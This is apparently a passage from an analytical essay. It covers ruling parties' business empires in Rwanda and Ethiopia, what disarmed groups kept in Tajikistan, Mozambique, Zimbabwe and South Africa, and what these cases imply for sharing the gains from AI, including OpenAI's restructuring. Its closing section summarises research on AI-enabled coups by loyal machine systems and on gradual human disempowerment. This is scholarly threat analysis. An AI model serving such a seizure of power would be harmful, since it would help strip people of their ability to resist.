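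The data are too poor to settle the argument. Tri-Star adopted proper accounting late, so Booth and Golooba-Mutebi could only infer that most of its early companies had been badly run and not very profitable. They relied heavily on 74 confidential interviews. They said one senior politician who enriched himself and went unpunished would disprove their claim about central control, but a secretive party can hide such a case. Rwanda's poverty statistics are also disputed. In 2019 the Financial Times concluded from household surveys that poverty had probably risen between 2010 and 2014, whereas the government had reported a fall.

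One example of the RPF's strictness has since become more ambiguous. The party removed Tribert Rujugiro, Rwanda's leading tycoon, from its national executive after Britain and South Africa questioned his tax affairs. He later went into exile and fell out with Kagame, and in 2017 the tax authority auctioned his shopping centre in Kigali. An investor could see the auction as ordinary tax enforcement, or as a warning about owning property in Rwanda without the party's protection.

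### EFFORT

The TPLF and its allies overthrew Ethiopia's military regime in 1991. *Rethinking business and politics in Ethiopia* (Vaughan and Gebremichael, 2011) reports that within months, senior members were founding companies in their own names with money and equipment from the war. Foreign donors were pleased at first, because they had feared that the new rulers would keep nationalising everything. One company, TransEthiopia, began with trucks that charities had donated for relief work in Tigray. A later law restricted how charities could run their own fleets, which left TransEthiopia very well placed to carry relief grain from the ports.

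In 1994 the Ethiopian government barred political parties from running businesses. The next year the shareholders of the TPLF's companies gave their shares, without compensation, to a new Endowment Fund for the Rehabilitation of Tigray (EFFORT). In law, the TPLF had given the companies away. An endowment has no shareholders, and Horn Affairs, an Ethiopian website, points out that the original donor keeps no claim to the capital or the profits. The RPF, by contrast, owns Crystal Ventures and can take its dividends.

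The TPLF kept control of EFFORT through appointments. The regional government, local governments and other associations chose a council, the council elected the board, and every board member was a senior TPLF figure. As long as the party ran Tigray, this gave it almost as much control over the companies as owning them would have.

| | Crystal Ventures | EFFORT |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Private company owned by the RPF | Charitable endowment |
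| Main businesses | Food and drink, construction, security, granite | Cement, textiles, engineering, construction, transport, trade, medicines |
| Estimated size | $500 million or $1.8 billion | $360 million in assets in 2010 |
| Money for the party | Dividends help pay for campaigns | Disputed |

EFFORT had lost about 40 per cent of its original cash by 2002, partly because its managers had left to run the war with Eritrea, but most of its companies were profitable by 2007. In 2010 it had more than 14,000 permanent employees, and others on contract. Later estimates are vaguer. *Rehabilitation cast aside as Endowment Fund squabble swallows Tigray* (Endale, 2024) cites a 2017 paper that counted at least 66 companies, and an analyst who thought EFFORT was probably the third-largest business group in Ethiopia.

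Vaughan and Gebremichael found no credible evidence that the companies had enriched individual party members, and little evidence that they had financed the party directly. Their research included 35 formal interviews and about 15 days of fieldwork, and EFFORT officials commented on drafts. Other researchers were much harsher. Endale summarises a 2019 paper in which Tefera Negash Gebregziabher alleged tax evasion, diversion of foreign aid to the party, and 2.9 billion birr in bank loans that became uncollectible.

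In the 1990s one EFFORT company imported and distributed fertiliser in Tigray, and another transported it over roads that a third had built. A charity with links to the TPLF organised the farm advice programme that supplied the fertiliser, and a lender with similar links provided the credit. Large private importers gradually left the Ethiopian market, complaining that the rules on import lot sizes and access to foreign currency were unfair. EFFORT's defenders said nobody else would have got fertiliser to rural areas. The government later let cooperatives and a state company take back much of the trade, so it didn't always put EFFORT's profits first.

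### The coalition and the war

Ethiopia's ruling coalition had four regional parties, each with an equal number of seats on its council and its own group of companies. Tigrayans are about 6 per cent of the population, but the TPLF had founded the coalition and dominated the army and security services. After years of protests in Oromia and Amhara, the country's two most populous regions, the coalition chose Abiy Ahmed, from its Oromo party, as prime minister in 2018. He removed TPLF members from senior posts. In late 2019 he merged the other parties into a new Prosperity Party, which the TPLF refused to join. The TPLF's leaders had already withdrawn to Tigray, where they still had a regional government and an armed force.

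EFFORT retreated with them. According to the researcher Jonah Wedekind, quoted by Endale, its contracts were cancelled and its assets stripped before the war, and its mining company lost salt concessions in the Afdera area to competitors. These losses could happen without anyone challenging EFFORT's title to its factories, because much of its income had depended on decisions by other governments.

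In September 2020 Tigray held an election in defiance of the federal government, which then withheld the region's budget grant. That November, Tigrayan forces attacked federal army bases there. A TPLF official called the attack pre-emptive, which fits Fearon's account of a declining side that fights while it still can. Eritrean troops joined the war on the federal side. *Renewed Fighting in Northern Ethiopia Effectively Shatters 2022 Peace Deal* (Getachew and Muhumuza 2026) cites an estimate by Ghent University researchers of about 500,000 civilian deaths.

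Two weeks into the war, the federal attorney general froze the bank accounts of 34 EFFORT companies on suspicion of financing terrorism. The state-owned firm Commercial Nominees and a board under the finance ministry took over managing them. Explosions badly damaged EFFORT's textile factory, looters stripped other businesses, and Tigrayan forces reportedly used the fund's resources.

The Pretoria agreement ended the war in November 2022. The TPLF agreed to disarm, and an interim administration took over the region. Endale reports that control of EFFORT passed from the party's central committee to the head of this administration, Getachew Reda. In July 2023, at the Ministry of Justice's request, the Federal Supreme Court lifted the ban on 21 of the companies and ended Commercial Nominees' role, according to Borkena's *Federal Supreme Court lift ban on conglomerate of 21 business companies*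 (2023).

### The fight over the fund

The TPLF then split. Chairman Debretsion Gebremichael's faction argued that EFFORT was party property. Getachew's faction wanted an audit and public oversight, as did the federal government. Endale's sources considered the fund the main cause of the split, because anyone who wanted to rule Tigray needed the support of its generals, and the generals needed money. Most of the sources were anonymous, and some may have had reasons to make the quarrel look motivated by greed. One source said that by late 2024 the generals were handling EFFORT's resources in practice. A finance ministry official said the generals had also told both factions not to publish the audit.

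Debretsion's faction forced Getachew out in March 2025, and two months later the national election board revoked the TPLF's registration as a party. In May 2026 the TPLF reconvened the regional council elected before the war, which made Debretsion regional president. This presumably gave him brief control of EFFORT. In September the TPLF formed an alliance with six other groups to overthrow Abiy, and fighting with the federal army resumed.

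The TPLF withdrew from Mekelle, the regional capital, and fighters allied with the federal government entered it on 4 October (Kazziha, *Ethiopia Sets Up Tigray Caretaker Government*, 2026). The government then appointed a six-month caretaker administration. *Ethiopia Establishes Six-Month Caretaker Administration in Tigray* (allAfrica, 2026) cites the constitution and an earlier federal law as the legal basis. According to Mereja's *Who controls Tigray?*, federal forces and their allies held most large towns in November, while the TPLF fought on in rural areas. Most of the caretaker administration's five executives had left the TPLF in the split, and one of them is in charge of the economy and reconstruction.

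It is unclear who now gives EFFORT's managers their orders. Its main cement works is just north of Mekelle, in the area that federal forces control. But Zegabi's *Statement Attributed to TPLF-Led Tigray Authorities Rejects Caretaker Administration* (2026) reports that the statement threatens any institution that cooperates with the caretaker administration. Zegabi could not confirm that the statement was genuine. A manager who obeys whichever side holds the town may be punished if the other side returns.

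### What ownership was worth without the state

Control of EFFORT passed from the TPLF to federal caretakers and then to the interim regional administration without anyone buying a share. The law had some effect, since the federal government froze the companies instead of confiscating them and later released many of them. But it released them only after the TPLF had accepted a peace that required it to disarm, and it gave them to the regional administration instead of the party.

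The endowment made this easier because it existed to benefit the people of Tigray, so whoever ran the region could claim to speak for them. If the TPLF had held shares in its own name, as the RPF does, it would have had a stronger legal claim, but prosecutors could have frozen its accounts just as quickly. A cement works is also easy to take over, because it can't be moved and other engineers can run it. One of Endale's sources said that TPLF officials had been unable to reach even EFFORT's foreign accounts since the war.

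Suppose the Delta's company earns $60 million a year while the Delta governs, including $25 million from licences and government contracts. Each year, the Delta has a 10 per cent chance of losing power for good. With D at 0.9, as before, $60 million a year for ever would be worth $600 million today. If the next government will take everything, the company is worth only about $316 million to the Delta. If the courts will let the Delta keep the other $35 million a year after it loses power, the company is worth about $482 million. Reliable courts are therefore worth about $166 million to the Delta while it is still in power.

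A ruling party without such courts has a strong reason never to lose power. This complicates the case for party-owned companies as a route to development, because the party will invest patiently only if it expects to stay in office. The RPF has held national power since 1994, so nobody knows whether Crystal Ventures would survive a change of government.

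## What excluded groups keep once they can no longer fight

The TPLF lost EFFORT after it had lost the federal government and then a war. Riek Machar lost his guaranteed post when South Sudan's president dissolved the government in 2026, years after the president's army had beaten Machar's. Both losses fit a simple argument:

1. A ruler shares offices and income with a rival only because excluding the rival risks a war.
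2. A rival that can no longer fight poses no such risk.
3. So once the rival can no longer fight, the ruler will withdraw its share.

A ruler may have reasons to pay a side that can no longer fight. The earlier inequality doesn't cover these, since it shows only when a side that can still fight will do so. Suppose the Delta has disarmed but still gets $400 million of the $1 billion annual oil income, and its engineers run the wells. If the Capital takes the whole income, many engineers emigrate, and from next year the wells earn only $550 million a year. The Capital gains $400 million this year but gets $50 million less in every later year than if it had kept sharing. With D at 0.9, those later losses are worth $450 million today, so the Capital does better to let the Delta keep its share.

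Now suppose the Capital's leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power each year. They discount the future more heavily and value the later losses at only about $213 million, so they take the money. The Delta's safety therefore depends partly on how secure the Capital's leaders feel in power.

The second premise also needs qualifying, because a group may be unable to fight a war even if it keeps its rifles, and may still be able to close a port after handing them in.

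### Tajikistan's opposition

The United Tajik Opposition, an alliance of Islamists, democrats and regional groups, asked for half the government and got 30 per cent of executive posts in June 1997. Heathershaw and Mullojonov (2018), in *Tajikistan Case Study*, report that the Afghan commanders who supplied the alliance had told it to move its fighters out of Afghanistan by the end of 1996. The opposition then had to either fight on without supplies or negotiate mostly on the government's terms.

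President Emomali Rahmon appointed 54 opposition members to government posts, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *General Agreement on the Establishment of Peace and National Accord in Tajikistan*. None got a key ministry, though the opposition's military commander, Mirzo Ziyoev, became minister of emergency situations, with his own troops. In 2000 the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund offered aid on condition that the government shrink. Noria Research's *The Dynamics of the Peace Process in Tajikistan* explains that officials then abolished or merged the bodies where the opposition held posts. Prosecutors brought flimsy charges against other opposition officials. Rahmon dismissed Ziyoev, the last senior opposition minister, in 2006. The accord still scores 76 for implementation after ten years, because the score also counts provisions such as the ceasefire and electoral reform.

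The opposition lost its share of power even though it never really disarmed. By the end of 1998 it had registered 6,238 fighters but handed in only 2,119 weapons. About 4,500 of its men joined the armed forces, mostly in units of their own. But the opposition had lost its foreign supplies, and many people in its home valleys resented its fighters for robbery and kidnapping. Without food, money or recruits, it could not make much use of the rifles it had hidden.

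Rahmon also purged his own side. In 2004 he jailed Ghaffor Mirzoev, the head of his presidential guard, whose militia had protected the country's huge aluminium smelter. Heathershaw and Mullojonov cite Jesse Driscoll's finding that commanders who had fought for the government were no more likely to survive than those who had fought against it. This fits poorly with the argument that a ruler will strip those who pose no threat. Rahmon went after men who still had some independent force, as soon as he could do so safely. The purges didn't always go smoothly, and fighting in the Rasht valley killed 98 people in 2010.

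The opposition's main party, the Islamic Renaissance Party, had no such force. RFE/RL describes it as loyal to the peace deal throughout later outbreaks of violence. *Marginalization of Tajikistan's Political Opposition Could Threaten Security* (Vinson 2015) reports that officials gave it less than 2 per cent of the vote in March 2015, which cost it its last two seats. In August the justice ministry ruled that it had too few members to remain registered, and it had ten days to shut down (Jamestown Foundation, *Tajikistan Bans Leading Opposition Party*). A deputy defence minister who had once fought for the opposition then led a short revolt, and by the end of September prosecutors had arrested 23 party leaders and the Supreme Court had declared the party a terrorist organisation (Yıldırım 2015, *Political crackdown and restrictions on Muslims increase in Tajikistan*). The order to close came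 before the revolt, so the revolt can't have been the original reason for it.

Tajikistan's Islamic Renaissance Party survived for nine years after the last opposition minister left office. Noria Research thinks Rahmon's circle moved slowly against the party because an open attack on the opposition had helped start the war in 1992. Letting the party hold two seats in parliament also took little power from him, and it probably made the country look better to donors.

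### Mozambique's Renamo

The rebel movement Renamo fought Mozambique's Frelimo government from 1977 until the 1992 peace accord. The accord let Renamo's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, have armed bodyguards until the 1994 election. *Prospects for a Sustainable Elite Bargain in Mozambique* (Vines, 2019) reports that he kept several hundred armed men for almost twenty years after that election.

Renamo's armed men won it no concessions while they stayed in camp. Its veterans had no pensions, because the rebels had paid no wages from which to deduct contributions, and Frelimo refused to change the rules. In April 2013 Renamo resumed its attacks, and Frelimo soon gave it seats on the electoral bodies and an amnesty. In 2015 parliament rejected Renamo's bill for more autonomous provinces, which would have kept half the tax on their minerals and gas, and Renamo attacked again until a truce at the end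 of 2016. Talks then led to constitutional amendments in 2018 that provided for elected provincial governors and promised district elections in 2024. The final deal of August 2019 added payments for disarmament and help with jobs, according to Chatham House.

This is good evidence for the first premise. Frelimo had ignored the pension claim in two election campaigns, then negotiated seriously once gunmen were ambushing convoys on the main roads. Renamo only had to frighten people while Frelimo's leaders were hoping to get rich from gas. It could not have captured the state, and Vines doubts it ever expected to.

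Frelimo won all ten governorships in October 2019, so Renamo gained only the right to compete for them. Renamo's fighters went home in stages. Manzoni (2023), in *Statement from the Personal Envoy of the United Nations Secretary-General for Mozambique*, counted 16 closed bases and 5,221 demobilised combatants. The last base closed on 15 June 2023. Club of Mozambique reports that Dhlakama's successor, Ossufo Momade, agreed to close it only after the president promised pensions.

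Seven weeks later, parliament voted 178 to 49 to remove the 2024 district elections from the constitution, without setting a new date. Renamo deputies warned of renewed violence, but Club of Mozambique reports that the opposition then stayed in the chamber to discuss the labour law.

The timing looks damning, but a legal restriction explains why Frelimo waited until the summer of 2023. Bulletin on the Political Process in Mozambique's *Elections 2023-2024* (2023) had pointed out that Frelimo could not amend the constitution without opposition support until five years after the last amendments took effect. That happened on 12 June 2018, allAfrica reports, so Frelimo's first chance came three days before the last base closed. It had submitted its proposal on 3 May, according to ConstitutionNet (2023). Frelimo also argued that the country could not afford another tier of government. Renamo's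 disarmament may explain why Frelimo felt safe to go ahead.

The pensions are evidence against the argument. allAfrica's *Mozambique* noted in April 2023 that the 2019 agreement did not cover them. By April 2025, according to Club of Mozambique, the government was paying pensions to 4,536 ex-combatants, about 87 per cent of those who had demobilised. They had already given up their last base by then. Pensions cost the government far less than sharing provinces would have, and donors were watching.

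Renamo fared badly in the disputed election of October 2024, falling from 60 seats to 28, and its leader, Momade, got 6 per cent of the presidential vote. In May 2025, former guerrillas who blamed him for the party's decline and for unpaid pensions occupied its headquarters until police removed them with gunfire and tear gas (Observador's *Ex-guerrilheiros da moçambicana Renamo reabrem sedes e esperam 20 dias pela direção* (2025)). In January 2026 they gave him six months to resign, Club of Mozambique reports. He stayed, and the party expelled a prominent critic and put off its next congress to late 2027, according to allAfrica.

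Frelimo faced a new threat from opponents who had no army. Supporters of Venâncio Mondlane, a presidential candidate who had left Renamo, blocked roads and borders for months after the 2024 election, and more than 300 people died in the unrest. In March 2025 the new president, Daniel Chapo, held talks with Mondlane.

### White-owned land in Zimbabwe

The white minority in Rhodesia, as Zimbabwe was then called, made up about 3 per cent of the population in 1979. Some 6,000 white farmers held around 40 per cent of the land, much of which settlers had taken by force. The Lancaster House agreement, which ended the war that December, reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for white voters for at least seven years. For ten years, the new government could in practice buy working farmland only if the owner agreed to sell.

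Within a couple of years of independence, Robert Mugabe's government commanded a merged army, and white Zimbabweans could no longer fight it. Parliament abolished their reserved seats in 1987, as soon as the constitution allowed, and legal protection for their land weakened in 1990. Yet they kept most of the big farms until 2000. If excluded groups kept only what they could fight for, Mugabe should have taken the farms about twenty years earlier. The farms earned a large part of the country's foreign currency and employed hundreds of thousands of people.

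By the late 1990s Mugabe was less secure. In 1997 war veterans had forced him to grant them large payments that the treasury could not afford. In February 2000 voters rejected his draft constitution. Many white farmers had backed the opposition, and within weeks veterans began occupying farms. In June Mugabe's party won only 62 of the 120 elected seats, against 57 for the main opposition party.

The Supreme Court ruled the seizures unlawful in December. The government forced out the chief justice, and in 2005 it changed the constitution to stop owners from challenging seizures in court. Most of the roughly 4,500 remaining white farmers lost their land. Well over 100,000 Black families received plots, and so did many politicians and officers. By 2008 the economy had shrunk by more than a third, partly because farm exports collapsed.

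This fits the example of the insecure Capital. Mugabe needed land to hand out before the next vote, and exports would fall only later. But the farmers had also become dangerous again, this time through their money and their influence over farm workers' votes. A harmless minority might have kept its farms longer.

### White-owned property in South Africa

White South Africans still commanded the army and police when they gave up political control in 1994, and a former army chief, Constand Viljoen, claimed he could raise tens of thousands of men. The interim constitution promised cabinet posts for five years to any party with at least 5 per cent of the seats. The National Party, which had governed under apartheid, left the cabinet in 1996.

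The supporters of South Africa's National Party kept their property. The 1996 constitution allows the state to expropriate land for redistribution, but requires compensation that is "just and equitable". The government of the African National Congress (ANC) had hoped to transfer 30 per cent of white-owned farmland within five years, but fell far short. A 2017 government audit found that white owners still held 72 per cent of individually owned farmland. Owners paid something for this security through taxes, which financed pensions and grants for poor Black families, and large companies sold stakes to Black investors, often on easy terms.

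Between 2004 and 2009, the ANC had the two-thirds majority it needed to rewrite the property clause but didn't do so. In 2021, it tried to allow expropriation without compensation but got only 204 of the 267 votes it needed. A radical party voted against the change because it wanted the state to go further and take custody of all land.

President Cyril Ramaphosa signed a new Expropriation Act in January 2025. It allows a court or official to set compensation at zero where that is just and equitable, for example if an owner has abandoned the land or is only waiting for its price to rise. Owners can challenge the amount in court. By then the ANC had lost its majority and was governing with the Democratic Alliance, which draws much of its support from white voters. The Democratic Alliance challenged the act in court, and the United States cut off aid, citing the act among its reasons.

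South Africa's law gives the state far less power than Zimbabwe's government took. But Zimbabwe's farmers also looked fairly safe nineteen years after their settlement, so South Africa's record so far can't prove the protection is permanent.

### What protected the weaker side

| Possible protection | Tajik opposition | Renamo | White farmers in Zimbabwe | White owners in South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
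| Skills and capital that could leave | Few | Few | Skills, but not the land | Skills and a great deal of capital |
| Courts | The president chose the judges' council | Frelimo could change the constitution | Ruled for the farmers, until the government replaced the chief justice | Independent, and the government usually obeyed |
| Splits among the rulers | The president purged rivals on both sides | Frelimo hardliners blocked some concessions | Mugabe needed the veterans | The ANC disagreed about land, then lost its majority |
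| Foreign patrons | Cut off supplies before the deal | Donors and a UN envoy | Britain objected but had little leverage | Investors and trading partners |
| Tax and export value | Low | Low | High | Very high |

The ability to leave the country seems to have mattered most in South Africa. Several of its largest companies, including Anglo American and South African Breweries, moved their main share listings to London in 1999, which showed the ANC how easily capital could leave. Farmers cannot move their land, so the Zimbabweans who took their skills to Zambia had to leave their farms behind.

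Courts help excluded groups only if the ruler obeys them. Zimbabwe's judges ruled for the farmers, but this made little difference. Splits among rulers can help or hurt excluded groups. In Zimbabwe, Mugabe's need to satisfy the veterans made the farmers' position worse. In Tajikistan, foreign patrons did more for Rahmon than for his opponents. Russia and China supported him, and Russia also gave work to young Tajik men who might otherwise have joined a rebellion.

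The ability to strike protects people whose work the rulers need. Black South Africans could not have defeated the apartheid army, but their unions could shut the mines and factories, and millions of workers stayed at home in August 1992 after talks stalled. White owners had similar leverage after 1994 because they could stop investing.

Offices also seem easier to take away than property or pensions. White Zimbabweans lost their reserved seats thirteen years before they lost their farms, and Renamo's veterans got pensions while the party lost the district elections. Cheng and colleagues suggest that sharing political and economic rents may be a more stable way to include elites than formal power-sharing. But Mirzoev lost the smelter as well as his command, so a business that depends on the president's favour may be no safer than a government post.

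### Threats, competition and norms

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make the best-known argument that the powerful share when threatened. They ask why rich elites gave poor people the vote when they could have offered money. They attribute this to a commitment problem, since the elite has no reason to keep paying once the crowds go home.

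Suppose the farmers who live under the Capital's rule could overthrow it only in a crisis year. A revolution would bring them $300 million a year permanently, worth $3 billion today with D at 0.9. The most the Capital can offer in a crisis is that year's entire income of $1 billion. If it pays that much in every crisis and crises occur in one year in ten, the offer is worth $1.9 billion today, so the farmers revolt. If crises occur in half of all years, the offer is worth $5.5 billion and they accept. They prefer the offer to revolution when crises occur in more than about 22 per cent of years.

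A group that often poses a threat can rely on repeated payments, but one that poses a threat only briefly should use that time to change who makes the decisions. Winning the vote does this for a group that is a majority. South Africa is one of Acemoglu and Robinson's main cases, and the Black majority's gains there fit this argument well.

The vote helps a minority much less. If the Delta has a fifth of the voters, it can lose every election under fair rules. White Zimbabweans and white South Africans were both in this position, and the model is less useful for explaining why only the white South Africans kept their property.

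Other scholars put more weight on competition within the elite. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Lizzeri and Persico argue that many powerful people in nineteenth-century Britain wanted a wider electorate because they wanted things like clean water, which politicians have to provide to win over a large number of voters. Politicians can bribe a small number with jobs and contracts instead. In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ansell and Samuels argue that newly rich groups push for democracy because they fear that the state will take their wealth.

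Women's suffrage is harder to explain with the threat account, because few governments feared a revolution by women. Dawn Teele argues in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that politicians gave women the vote where they needed new supporters and an organised movement could help deliver them. If she is right, a group with no means of fighting can gain a share of power when rulers compete for its support. But Aidt and Franck (2015) found that English voters near the rural riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect reformers, which supports Acemoglu and Robinson's threat account.

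Norms are difficult to separate from interests. The ANC committed itself in 1955 to a country for both Black and white people, long before it had investors to reassure. But Mugabe also promised reconciliation when he took office in 1980, and he seems to have kept that promise to white farmers until his own position was in danger. An observer could not have predicted from public promises alone whether South Africa or Zimbabwe would protect its white minority.

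The threat account probably works best for explaining how groups first win a share, as with Renamo after 2013. Competition among rulers explains more about what happens to that share later. It led Mugabe to take the farms, and it left the ANC dependent on a partner that opposed expropriation.

### Why four cases cannot settle the matter

An excluded group that can no longer fight may still have six protections: its skills and capital, the courts, splits among the rulers, foreign patrons, its value as a source of taxes, and its ability to strike. If each can be present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and four countries can provide examples of at most four. South Africa had nearly all six protections at once, so nobody can tell from its history whether the courts would have been enough without mobile capital.

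The cases also differ in what the weaker side had to lose. The Tajik opposition and Renamo were armed movements seeking offices and money from the state, while the white minorities were wealthy groups trying to keep what they already owned. Property might generally be safer than office, or these owners might have been more useful to the government.

Well-known cases may also be misleading. People write about Tajikistan and Zimbabwe because something dramatic happened there, and they write less about disarmed groups that quietly keep their share. The socialist Reds lost Finland's civil war in 1918, and thousands were executed or died in prison camps. The Social Democrats, many of whose members had fought for the Reds, won 80 of 200 seats in parliament the next year and formed a government in 1926. They had no army, but they had many voters and strong unions, and Finland's leaders had reason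 to want national unity because Soviet Russia was next door.

A fair test would need a list of groups that had lost the ability to fight, chosen without regard to what happened to them afterwards. Researchers would have to date each group's loss and record its offices, income and property every year. The Ethnic Power Relations dataset records access to office for many of these groups, but it would not cover Renamo's pensions or Zimbabwe's farms.

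## What the evidence implies for agreements to share the gains from AI

Finland's Social Democrats recovered without an army because employers still needed their members' labour and politicians still needed their votes. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect advanced systems to do most work more cheaply than people can. Many people might then depend on payments from the systems' owners, and have little to threaten them with if the payments stopped.

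A few agreements to share the gains from AI already exist. OpenAI promised in 2019 that its largest profits would go to a nonprofit, then replaced that promise in 2025. Politicians and AI companies have since proposed giving the public shares or dividends.

### What each party could withhold today

AI companies need chips, electricity, customers and permission to operate, so many people can still obstruct them. The table gives rough judgements of this leverage, since nobody has measured it.

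| Party | What it could withhold today | What could weaken that leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Governments of countries with leading AI companies | Permits, contracts, enforcement by courts | Reliance on the companies for revenue and defence |
| AI companies | Access to their systems, investment, tax revenue | Rivals with similar systems |
| Shareholders | New capital, votes at company meetings | Profits large enough to make new capital unnecessary |
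| Workers | Labour, and the taxes on it | Systems that do the same work for less |
| Countries without leading AI companies | Markets, minerals, data-centre sites, some essential equipment | Other suppliers |

The groups overlap, since a worker may own shares through her pension and can usually vote. Countries without leading AI companies also differ widely. The Netherlands has the only manufacturer of the machines that print the most advanced chips, while Malawi has nothing comparable.

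### Losing the need for workers and soldiers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future AI economy with countries that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by taxes on workers has a financial reason to keep them educated and healthy, but one funded by oil can neglect them. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken this incentive for governments and companies almost everywhere.

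Drago and Laine begin with a hypothetical large company where an AI system does a junior analyst's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the analyst costs. The company stops hiring juniors, later dismisses those it has, and then automates the managers above them. Competition forces reluctant firms to follow. Eventually some companies employ nobody, though Drago and Laine call this their most speculative claim. They expect regulation and unions to slow the process and think robots for physical work are further away.

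They also cite a scenario modelled by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages fall sharply but then recover because the share of tasks that only people can do stops shrinking. Workers' leverage may therefore depend on whether some valuable work remains that machines can't do.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make a similar argument about force. Even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse an order. If AI systems surpassed the best human experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking, a small group or even one person might seize power without their help. Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that such a coup could happen in an established democracy.

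If they are right, a merged army would no longer protect the weaker side, because machines loyal to a single commander would not obstruct an attack on that side, as its own officers might.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, government and other institutions as AI takes over the roles through which they exercise it. This could happen without a planned seizure of power, a sudden technical breakthrough or a hostile AI system. A bargain would help little in that case, because the owners who signed it might lose control too.

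All three works rest on reasoning about incentives, and none has an example of a country where this has already happened. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, observes that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. People who see their leverage shrinking may instead use what remains to slow AI down. But workers in one country may hesitate to do this if they expect another country to keep developing it.

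Norway is an exception to the oil comparison, since its government has oil wealth and still looks after its citizens. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that people should secure their rights before the money arrives. But Norway still needs its workers, so its example can't show how a government would treat citizens whose work it didn't need.

### Whether owners would respect the law for their own sake

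A more hopeful argument is that owners will uphold property law because it protects them from one another. If a government lets ten companies confiscate the public's shares, each company has to worry that the other nine will take its shares next. The public might therefore keep its stake even without any leverage.

Suppose AI earns $1 trillion a year, with $90 billion going to each of ten companies and $100 billion to the public. Each company could gain $10 billion a year by helping to take the public's share. With D at 0.9, as in the earlier model, the company would be worse off if this created more than about a 1.2 per cent chance each year of losing everything in a later seizure. If the public received half of the income, each company could gain $50 billion a year, and the annual risk would have to exceed about 11 per cent to deter it. On this reasoning, a small public stake is safer than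 a large one.

The argument fails if owners can rob outsiders without endangering themselves, as they often have. White South Africans upheld property law among themselves while using it to exclude everyone else. The Natives Land Act of 1913 confined Black land ownership to about 7 per cent of the country, but white owners' titles remained secure for the rest of the century.

Property law also doesn't help people who own no property. A stake can lawfully shrink if its holders, or those who act for them, agree to new terms.

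### How OpenAI rewrote its promise

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a company to raise money. Investors and employees could earn a capped return, and everything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would generate orders of magnitude more value than it owed investors and employees.

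OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and if the stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was a single-digit multiple. In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would raise the 100-times cap by 20 per cent a year from 2025, doubling it in about four years.

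In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would give up control and concentrate on philanthropy. The proposal had to clear review by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". She and her Californian colleague obtained 20 concessions before letting the restructuring go ahead in October 2025. The next table draws on *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee.

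| | Before | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's shares | Reportedly about 2% | Reportedly worth $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Profits above the cap | All go to the nonprofit | No cap | No cap, but a right to more shares in some circumstances |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and can halt the release of a model |
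| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No special right |

The nonprofit's right to more shares is a warrant that pays off only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would then receive, or the old caps in full, so outsiders can't calculate how much the nonprofit gained or lost.

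Suppose the old caps would have limited the company's owners to $1 trillion in total, including 2 per cent for the nonprofit. This simplified example ignores the warrant, any new shares that would dilute the 26 per cent, and the delay before people receive the money.

| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit's share under the old caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
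| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Under these assumptions, the new terms are better for the nonprofit if the company pays out less than about $1.3 trillion and worse if it pays out more. The nonprofit probably gave up the most in the case the caps were designed for, where AI becomes enormously profitable. The warrant could make up some of the difference.

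In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, makes the opposing case that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The commitment problem makes this a serious argument, since a company powerful enough to earn trillions might also be powerful enough to break its old promises. Shares worth $130 billion today could be better than a claim to future profits that nobody could collect. But the nonprofit set no timetable for its initial $25 billion commitment to health and protection against AI's risks.

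The change was formally a renegotiation, and the attorneys general secured much better terms for the public than those originally proposed. They could do so because they could take OpenAI to court. The conditions give them 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the nonprofit's rights, and they can hire experts to examine it at OpenAI's expense. Few peace agreements after civil wars have had a guarantor with similar legal powers.

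The nonprofit's own representatives are less reassuring because, when the change took effect, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. Most of the people meant to restrain the company were therefore also running it. Burundi's ruling party similarly fills the seats reserved for Tutsi with its own members. The other shareholders can also help to dismiss the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of them in a year.

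Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside shareholder, bargained on its own behalf and had a contract to trade, while humanity had no comparable one. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

### Shares and dividends for the public

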